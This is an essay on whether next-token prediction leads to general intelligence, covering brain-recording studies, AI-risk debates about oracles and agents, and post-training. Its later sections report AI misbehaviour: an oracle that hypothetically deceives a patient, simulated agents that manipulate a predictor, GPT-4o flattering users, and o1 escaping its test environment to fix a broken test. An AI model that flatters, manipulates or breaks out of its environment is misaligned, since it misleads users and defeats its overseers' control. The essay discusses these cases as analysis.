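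Turing almost entirely missed how much computing power and text a predictor would need. He wrote that it was "probably not necessary to increase the speed of operations of the machines at all", because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He saw programming as the main obstacle, and calculated that about 60 people could write the whole program in 50 years. Mahoney was right that researchers should allow programs more processing time and memory as hardware improved, but wrong to want a limit on data. He thought that "only the training/test data should be limited".

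Other writers did make forecasts about computing power. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. His estimate covered only the power needed to run a mind, and training one is a separate requirement. If each instruction does one arithmetic operation, a computer of that speed would have taken about a century to train GPT-3.

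Training computation grows with the product of parameters and text, so the underestimates of memory and text also multiply. A network that fits into Turing's billion bits could have about 60 million parameters of 16 bits each. Training it once on Mahoney's gigabyte, about 240 million tokens, would take around 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, which the 2006 home computer could finish in under four months. GPT-3 used about 1,250 times as much text and 2,800 times as much memory for its parameters, so its training took about 3.5 million times as much computation. By this measure, omitting computing power was a much larger error than underestimating memory or text.

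But more computing power would not have been enough without more text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that BabyLM's rules limit the number of words and passes through the data, but not the number of operations. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the computing power entrants used and their models' scores in the 2025 text tracks.

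## Prediction in the brain and in language models

People learn language from far less text than the GPT models do, but many neuroscientists think the brain also learns by predicting. If they are right, the human mind may be evidence that prediction can lead to general intelligence. In recent years, researchers have looked for such evidence by comparing language models with recordings of people's brain activity.

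### Predictive processing

Neuroscientists call this theory predictive processing or predictive coding. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published its best-known early version in 1999, as a computer model of the part of the brain that handles vision. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it into a general theory of the brain. In 2013, the philosopher Andy Clark argued that it might provide a unified account of perception and action.

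The theory treats the brain as a series of levels. In vision, lower levels respond to simple features such as edges, and higher levels to whole objects. *A neuro-cognitive model of comprehension based on prediction and unification* applies the same scheme to language, with sounds at the bottom, then syllables, words and phrases, and meaning at the top. Each higher level predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level returns the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and the actual signal, and the higher level corrects its estimate. In simplified form:

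new estimate = old estimate + weight × error

If the estimate is 10, the signal is 14 and the weight is 0.5, the estimate moves half the remaining distance to the signal at each step, first to 12 and then to 13. *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders* explains that the weight depends on how reliable the signal is. In a noisy room, a listener should rely more on expectations and less on the sound. Schmidhuber's 1991 networks worked in a similar way, since the lower network sent the higher one only the inputs it had failed to predict.

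People often treat three separate claims as one theory:

- **The brain predicts.** It uses what it already knows to anticipate what a person will see or hear.
- **The brain learns by predicting.** Errors change its connections, so its later predictions are better. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, describes predictive coding as a theory of this kind.
- **Prediction is all the brain does.** Perception, action and motivation are all ways to reduce prediction error.

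A brain could make predictions from knowledge it acquired in some other way, so evidence that it predicts doesn't show that it learns by predicting. The claim that prediction is all the brain does is much harder to defend. Critics ask why, if so, people don't stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and others reply that people expect to eat, move and meet other people, so a dark room would soon violate their expectations. But this reply treats goals as predictions, whereas Hutter's theory of AIXI keeps the two separate.

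### Surprising words

Long before the GPT models, researchers knew that the brain responds differently to unexpected words. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people reading sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks." About 400 milliseconds after the odd word, the recordings showed a negative change in voltage, now known as the N400.

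Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, connects the difficulty of a word to its surprisal, −log₂ P(word | earlier words), which is the quantity that researchers average to score a language model. Suppose each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to the time a person spends on a word. With made-up probabilities, the bread sentence would give:

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Extra reading time |
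|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 1/2 | 1 bit | 4 ms |
| jam | 1/16 | 4 bits | 16 ms |
| socks | 1/65,536 | 16 bits | 64 ms |

Many experiments have found that surprisal helps predict reading times. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, surprisal also predicts the size of the N400, even when the probabilities come from simple n-gram models.

These results show that people are sensitive to how predictable a word is, but both effects appear after the word does. The brain may have predicted "butter", or it may just have found "socks" harder to fit into the sentence. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that Hale originally proposed surprisal as a measure of how hard a word is to integrate into a sentence's grammar. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the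 brain and large language models* notes that the N400 also occurs with predictable words. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* accepts that prediction affects the N400, but concludes that understanding a sentence probably involves both prediction and integration.

### How researchers fit a language model to a brain

Language models let researchers study the question in more detail, because they provide thousands of numbers for each word as well as a probability. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used a five-step method in *The neural architecture of language*.

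1. People read or listen to language while a machine records their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy who need them for medical reasons.
2. The researchers run a language model on the same text and save the numbers from one of its layers.
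3. Using 80% of the text, they find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches each voxel's activity. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. They use these weights to predict the activity for the other 20%, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.
5. They divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best result that any model could achieve.

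Schrimpf and colleagues estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from other people's, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. For their main data set, the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32. A model that reached it would score 100%, which researchers describe as explaining all the "explainable variance". But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The rest is mostly noise and differences between people, so a perfect score doesn't mean a model explains everything the brain is doing.

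### Three studies that found a match

Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on brain recordings from 20 people in three data sets. The largest version of GPT-2, GPT2-XL, scored close to 100% on the two data sets in which people read sentences, but only 32% on the one in which they listened to stories. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

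Schrimpf and colleagues also found that GPT2-XL scored about 51% before any training, when its parameters were random and it could not predict words. This result was harder to explain, but they suggested that the transformer design itself might resemble the brain in some way.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that people predict a word before hearing it. They first had 50 people play a whole-word version of Shannon's guessing game. The players tried to guess each of the 5,113 words in a 30-minute podcast and were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The share of players who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with GPT-2's estimate of how predictable the word was. When GPT-2 was given only two words of context, the correlation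 fell to 0.46.

Nine patients with epilepsy then listened to the same podcast, without being asked to predict anything, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues used a list of numbers representing each word to partly predict the activity that occurred up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the guess, and the activity afterwards matched the word the patients heard. Surprising words also produced more activity about 400 milliseconds after they began.

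Goldstein and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and the brain both predict the next word, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words according to their context. The second similarity is loose, because GPT-2 needs an error signal only during training, not to process a podcast transcript. In predictive coding, error signals pass between levels of the brain all the time.

*Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) compared GPT-2's activations with fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to short stories. The correlation reached 0.23 in the best-matching brain area, about 60% of the explainable signal. Adding information about later words, up to eight words ahead (about three seconds of speech), improved the match by 23% on average. Areas at the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than those nearer the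 ears. If this interpretation is right, the brain predicts further ahead than the next token, which is what GPT-2 was trained to predict.

### A good match without prediction

A model might match the brain because both represent useful features of language, whether or not the brain learned those features by predicting. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, tested this with five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. They took 97 sets of numbers from various language systems and measured how well each matched the brain. They also measured how useful each set was for other purposes:

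| What the numbers are useful for | Correlation with brain match |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Reconstructing the numbers in the other sets | 0.864 |
| Reconstructing numbers from an English-to-German translation system | 0.780 |

The reasoning that Schrimpf and colleagues applied to prediction would, if applied to the last row, suggest that the brain understands English by translating it into German, but none of the five people spoke fluent German. A simpler explanation is that some sets contain more information about language in general, which helps with all of these tasks.

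Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but a layer about three-quarters of the way through matched brain activity better, and adding the last layer did not improve the match in any brain area. This weakens the case that these areas hold predictions of the next word, although fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect them. Antonello and Huth regard their results as a reason to doubt the evidence for predictive coding, not as evidence against it.

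Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three data sets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The earlier study had divided the recordings at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the 80% used for training and the 20% used for testing. Brain signals change slowly, so recordings made close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Features that encoded only which recordings were close together predicted brain signals better than GPT2-XL did on the main data set.

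When Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage together, simple features did almost as well as GPT2-XL on that data set:

| Features | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 2.2% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 3.2% |
| The same, plus word senses and grammar | 3.5% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |
| All of these together | 3.8% |

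Sentence length and position also explained nearly all of the untrained model's success, so there is no need to assume that the transformer design resembles the brain. GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the recordings of people listening to stories.

This reanalysis seriously weakens the 2021 study, but not all later studies. Antonello and Huth had much more data per person and tested their models on a separate story, and they still found that models that predicted better also matched the brain better. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features may matter more in larger data sets. The fixed word lists are also more than a technical nuisance, because they contain information about meaning.

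### Did the brain predict the word, or did the statistics?

Schönmann and colleagues raised a different problem with the brain activity that Goldstein and colleagues found before each word. Because neighbouring words are related, activity before a word could seem to contain a prediction of it even if the brain had made none. For example, the word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so the numbers that represent "Holmes" can help a researcher predict the brain's response to "Sherlock".

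To test this, they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot predict anything. The numbers representing a word still partly predicted the sound before it, and did so better for more predictable words. Goldstein and colleagues had interpreted the same two patterns in brain recordings as signs of prediction. The patterns also appeared in the sound of the original podcast, and removing repeated word pairs or information about the previous word did not eliminate them. The same reasoning may explain the result for GPT-2's wrong guesses, because those guesses also depend on the preceding words.

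Azizpour and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In their recordings, the activity before a word remained after they controlled for relations between words. If the brain had activated its representation of the word early, this activity should have matched the brain's later representation of the word, but it did not. Instead, they found signs that the brain was still representing earlier words.

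Neither study rules out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues think other evidence supports prediction in language, including the effects of surprisal. Antonello adds that matching numbers to recordings can reveal only correlations, and that researchers will need experiments that test causes.

### When better prediction is less human

Oh and Schuler (2022), in a paper on why the surprisal of larger models matches human reading less well, compared 17 language models from three families, including GPT-2, with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model's surprisal matched the reading times best, and the match got worse as the models got larger and better at prediction. Among many earlier models, better predictors had matched human reading more closely, as might be expected if people and language models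 were doing the same thing.

The larger models were too good at predicting names, other nouns and adjectives. A person may hesitate over an unfamiliar name that appeared many times in a model's training data. In a 2023 follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, most models matched people most closely after training on roughly two billion tokens, and the match got worse as training continued. Two billion tokens is about 1.5 billion words, which is close to Moore's estimate of what a person hears in a lifetime, though this may be a coincidence.

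Using many of the same stories, Schrimpf and colleagues had found that models that were better at predicting the next word also matched reading times better. They compared very different kinds of models and used all the numbers in each model's last layer, while Oh and Schuler compared models within a family and used only surprisal. A large model could therefore contain the information needed to predict human reading even if its own predictions are less like a person's.

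Recent brain studies also disagree about the effect of size. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (2025) found that larger models, and models given more context, better matched both the content and the timing of brain activity. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) found that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponded to the order of activity in Broca's area, a region important for language. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work in which models came close to their best match with brain activity after training on only 100 million words, and further gains in prediction did not improve the match.

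Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter tests to existing brain recordings. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a basic set of features, but none also beat controls such as random numbers or the model's own numbers shifted to the wrong time. The method could detect real similarities, since repeated recordings of brains passed a relevant part of it. But a positive result is hard to get because a model must pass every test, and Jia does not present the outcome as a general verdict on language models.

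### What a shared objective would show

These studies provide little evidence that the brain learns by predicting. A language model would probably match the brain fairly well even if the brain learned in some other way, because both have to represent the same words, meanings and grammar. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet understand the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

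If better experiments did show that people learn language by predicting the next word, it would be less surprising that GPT models learned to write fluent English, since a very different system would have learned the same way. We would learn much less about general intelligence, because the recordings come mainly from the brain's language network, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that this network is not the whole mind. Some people with severe damage to it can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems.

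Predictive processing also began as a theory of vision, and its supporters apply it to everything people sense and do. If it is right, the brain became intelligent by predicting sights, sounds and the results of its own actions, with a body and needs to guide it. This would support Schmidhuber's proposal for agents with world models at least as much as it would support training a network only on text. The brain would be evidence that prediction is enough by itself only if it did nothing else, and none of these experiments tests that claim.

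The case for language models doesn't depend on the brain working the same way, because GPT-3 acquired its skills by predicting text. If Oh and Schuler's finding extends to models of its size, GPT-3 did so after better prediction had stopped making models more like human readers.

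## AI-risk writers on predictors and agents

If the brain learns by predicting, it does so in a body that has needs and has to act. A machine that only predicts has no needs, and AI-risk writers asked whether that would make it safe. They also asked whether its owners would be content with a machine that didn't act. Most of this argument took place before 2018, and almost none of it was about predicting text.

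### Insight or accumulated content

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI-risk charity the Singularity Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a general intelligence from a few deep insights. The program might then rewrite its own code and surpass human ability within weeks or hours. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mostly from a very large store of particular knowledge and skills, which he called content. He expected many organisations to build up and trade this content over years. He defended Douglas Lenat's Cyc project because it at least took the need for knowledge seriously.

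Neither of them proposed that a machine could get its content by predicting text. The GPT models support Hanson's view of how much content matters, since GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and improved on it mainly through size and more training. But a single network learned the content from public writing and did not need a market in specialised parts.

In October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the world's strongest Go player without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view and wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate. GPT-2, which appeared 16 months later, learned everything it could do from human writing.

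### Karnofsky's prediction function

A much more direct claim about prediction came out of a phone call between Holden Karnofsky, who was running the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who supported the Singularity Institute. They published the call and the emails that followed it in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky described a program that would work in four steps.

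1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. Go through a list of possible actions and predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome against the request.
4. Report the best action and its likely consequences, then stop.

He thought only the second step needed anything beyond what people and computers could already do. If its prediction function were as good as a person's but ran on better hardware with more data, it "would seem to be an AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

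Karnofsky made this claim on a known date and defended it for weeks against someone who disagreed, so he deserves credit for getting the direction right. He was less accurate about how it would happen. He thought engineers would probably arrive at the function by working out how people predict and copying it. He doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. The GPT models learned from ordinary text, without anyone first having to understand the brain.

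Another difference is that his function predicted what would happen if the user took a certain action, while a language model predicts what someone would write next. The two predictions often agree, because people write about the results of actions. They differ when most writers are wrong or have a reason to mislead.

Tallinn accepted that such a predictor might have no drive to do anything, but called the arrangement unstable because someone could connect a "trivial 'master' program" that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best next action and then carried it out. In his example, the program queries the predictor for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this extension would probably be easy, but he was more worried that a person would use the predictor to take over the world.

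A third person on the call was Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI during the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then co-founded Anthropic. He suggested that within a few years Google, Facebook or a similar company might come up with insights that changed how people viewed intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and start-ups. Amodei was closer to being right, though he didn't say what the insights would be.

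### Oracles and tools

Other writers used the term "oracle" for a system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI. They were concerned with an oracle that was already superintelligent, rather than with how to train one.

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that discussions of AI risk assumed an agent locked in a box. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another road. He said that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then displays the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can choose the second step, he argued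 that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of general AI.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky answered that most of the danger is hidden in the first step. A program cannot check every possible action, so it must search for promising ones, and the search method affects what it recommends. It must also choose what to tell the user. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program selects reports that will turn out to be accurate. It might report that the patient will soon die, because if the report makes the patient despair and die, it was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

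Yudkowsky also doubted that one simple predictive algorithm, copied from the brain, could produce superhuman plans. His example was solving a Rubik's Cube from any position in at most 20 moves. Nobody can do this by ordinary human planning, but after decades of work researchers wrote a program that did it using a different method. He argued that an oracle that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

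The objection about reports does not apply well to a model that has only been pretrained. Pretraining scores each prediction against existing text, so it never rewards an answer for its effect on a reader. The point about Rubik's Cube has held up better, since language models solve the Tower of Hanoi more reliably by writing a program than by listing the moves.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took a position between these two. Bostrom thought an oracle would be easier to contain than an agent, but warned that its owner could misuse it and that it might act to make the world easier to predict. He also thought a powerful enough tool could find dangerous plans while searching for good ones. His survey of routes to superintelligence covered brain emulation, genetic selection and several others, but did not single out training a machine to predict text.

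### Why people would turn predictors into agents

Taken together, these exchanges contain an argument that became more important than the question of whether oracles are safe.

1. Training a system to predict gives it no result to bring about in the world.
2. Most useful work consists of choosing actions, seeing what happens and choosing again.
3. A person can do this with the predictor's help, but people are slow and expensive.
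4. Owners will therefore connect the predictor to software that acts, and train it to act well.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay Gwern first published in 2016, gives the fullest version of this argument. Its economic part relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. As the software improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the supervisor.

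Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions. It can also decide what data to collect and how long to work on a problem. A data set of random robot-arm movements might contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that data could not learn to grip. An agent can try its best movement, improve it slightly and try again. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

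The argument that an agent is at least as capable as a tool depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. Learning by trial and error can require an enormous number of attempts, which was a major weakness of the method in 2016. In the current version of his essay, Gwern calls the method a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. This fits well with what developers later did, but he has revised the page since the GPT models appeared, so the line may not be a forecast.

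*Tools want to become agents* adds a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the AI itself is one of the most useful resources available, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Agents inside the ideal predictor

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a predictor could contain agents that nobody had put there. He was writing about Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives weight to every program that fits the data, and more weight to shorter ones. His argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later restated, has four steps.

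1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of them.
2. These beings might work out that someone outside is using their universe's output to make decisions.
3. They could arrange for the output to match the outsider's data, which would give their program more weight.
4. At an important moment, they could change the output to influence the decision.

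Christiano based this idea on counting bits. If only one such civilisation in a thousand would try this, specifying one that does takes about ten extra bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A straightforward program has to describe our universe and then locate one camera on one planet in it, which may take far more bits.

Critics replied that the beings could never find out which part of their universe supplies the output, so they could not control it. Christiano answered that they could influence many possible parts at once with little effort. Another objection is that no being inside a computable universe could calculate exactly what Solomonoff's predictor would do. The dispute is still open.

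Solomonoff's theorem does not settle whether the predictor is safe, because it limits the total size of the predictor's errors but not when they occur, and a few errors at well-chosen moments could do a lot of damage. Christiano's argument has little direct bearing on GPT-3, since training a network does not involve running every possible program. It did raise the possibility that a system without goals could predict well by representing things that have goals.

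### Simulators and predictors

This possibility became practical with GPT-3, because people with goals wrote most of its training text. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), a writer known as janus argued that GPT-3 fitted poorly into earlier categories such as agent, oracle and tool. If a prompt begins like a conspiracy theorist's blog, the model will probably continue with the theorist's opinions. An oracle would answer truthfully, and an agent would pursue the same goal whatever the prompt contained.

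Janus proposed calling a language model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A simulated character may plan and scheme although the model has no plan, much as the laws of physics govern people without having their aims. According to Gwern, the danger of a tool coming to behave like an agent had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved good at playing agents.

A model can produce a goal-directed plan before anyone adds an instruction to act, which weakens Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Part of the distinction still holds, since a plan has no effect until a person or another program carries it out.

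Yudkowsky objected to a different implication, that a model trained on human writing could become no more intelligent than the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists "7,387 = 83 × 89". The writer could choose the two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to find the factors of 7,387 before they appear. Similarly, scientists can report results they learned from an experiment, but a perfect predictor would have to anticipate those results.

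Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's training task is harder than "being an actual human". Critics in the comments called this a confused comparison, because people also face tasks that no human performs perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level.

That narrower claim is right, but little follows from it about what a real model will learn. A model can get good at predicting routine text, as GPT-2 did, long before it can answer most factual questions, let alone predict the result of an experiment. One reviewer of the essay added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped relying on human text alone.

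### How post-training works

After pretraining, a model's probabilities estimate what people would write. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters in up to three stages so that the probabilities lead the model to produce what the developers want instead.

People write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to predict them. This is still next-token prediction, but on a small and carefully chosen set of text.

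**Preference rewards.** People compare several answers to the same request. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the scores account for the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also penalises the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

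Models can be trained with rewards for correct answers on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result. The model writes out its working and an answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Some of the ideas behind the second stage came from the people who had debated AI risk. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers.

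Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Post-training the full-sized model used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. That little training could hardly have taught the model most of what it knew, which suggests that it mainly made existing abilities easier to use.

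Preference rewards also revived Yudkowsky's worry about reports, because they train models to give answers for their effect on readers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour.

### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of training with rewards for correct answers. Its researchers started with a pretrained model and skipped the demonstrations. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the training program compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

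advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them.

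The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a 2024 American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem. Its written reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its steps without being shown how. This reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek began training the finished model, R1, on a few thousand readable demonstrations.

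R1 still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write. Whether it is still a next-token predictor depends partly on how the term is defined. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the label confuses levels of description, and that people are, in the same sense, predictors of their next sensory input.

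### Does reward training add new abilities?

In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University asked whether models like R1 had learned to solve new problems or had only become more reliable. They let each model try a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

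The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking. Each model attempts two problems, and the last two columns give the average share solved.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 2% | 26% | Over 99% |
| After reward training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue's team concluded that reward training mostly draws out solutions the pretrained model could already reach, and may narrow the range of solutions. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what it could solve.

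Other results from 2025 supported them. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Math, with random rewards, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had. However, random rewards generally failed to improve other families of models.

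Two replies limit the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues noted that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the reward-trained models stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given.

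The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Reward training that only made each step more reliable would therefore still let a model do work that it could almost never finish before. The evidence from 2025 suggests that pretraining supplied most of the underlying skills and that reward training determined how much models could do with them.

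### Who was right

Karnofsky came closest to being right, in expecting that predictors would come first. GPT-3 could do many tasks, but it pursued no goal of its own and did nothing until someone prompted it. Yudkowsky had thought it possible but unlikely that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself. GPT-3 was far from smarter than people, so it does not refute him. But he and those who agreed with him had given little reason to expect the first general systems to be passive.

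Gwern was right that acting and getting feedback would improve a system's reasoning as well as its usefulness. R1-Zero, like AlphaGo before it, moved from predicting human examples to learning from results. Gwern's argument that tools would be less intelligent than agents was less helpful for judging how capable a tool could become. In 2020 no agent trained by trial and error came close to GPT-3's range, and today's agents still begin with pretraining.

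Tallinn and Gwern were right that people would turn predictors into agents. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, a developer published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly asked the model for the next step towards a goal and carried it out. This was almost exactly Tallinn's master program, and it was as easy to write as he had expected, but it often got stuck or repeated itself. Useful agents required further training on long tasks. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November 2026, the best result had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic.

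Karnofsky had answered the argument about agents in 2012, but he pictured a reckless programmer racing for power, and thought security measures might stop such a person. Agents actually came from ordinary commercial pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their customers want them.

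The same page makes the stronger claim that training models to be effective also produces agent-like behaviour without anyone choosing it. It cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 with rewards for solving problems, so the case shows what can happen after such training, but it isn't evidence that a model trained only to predict text would have done the same.
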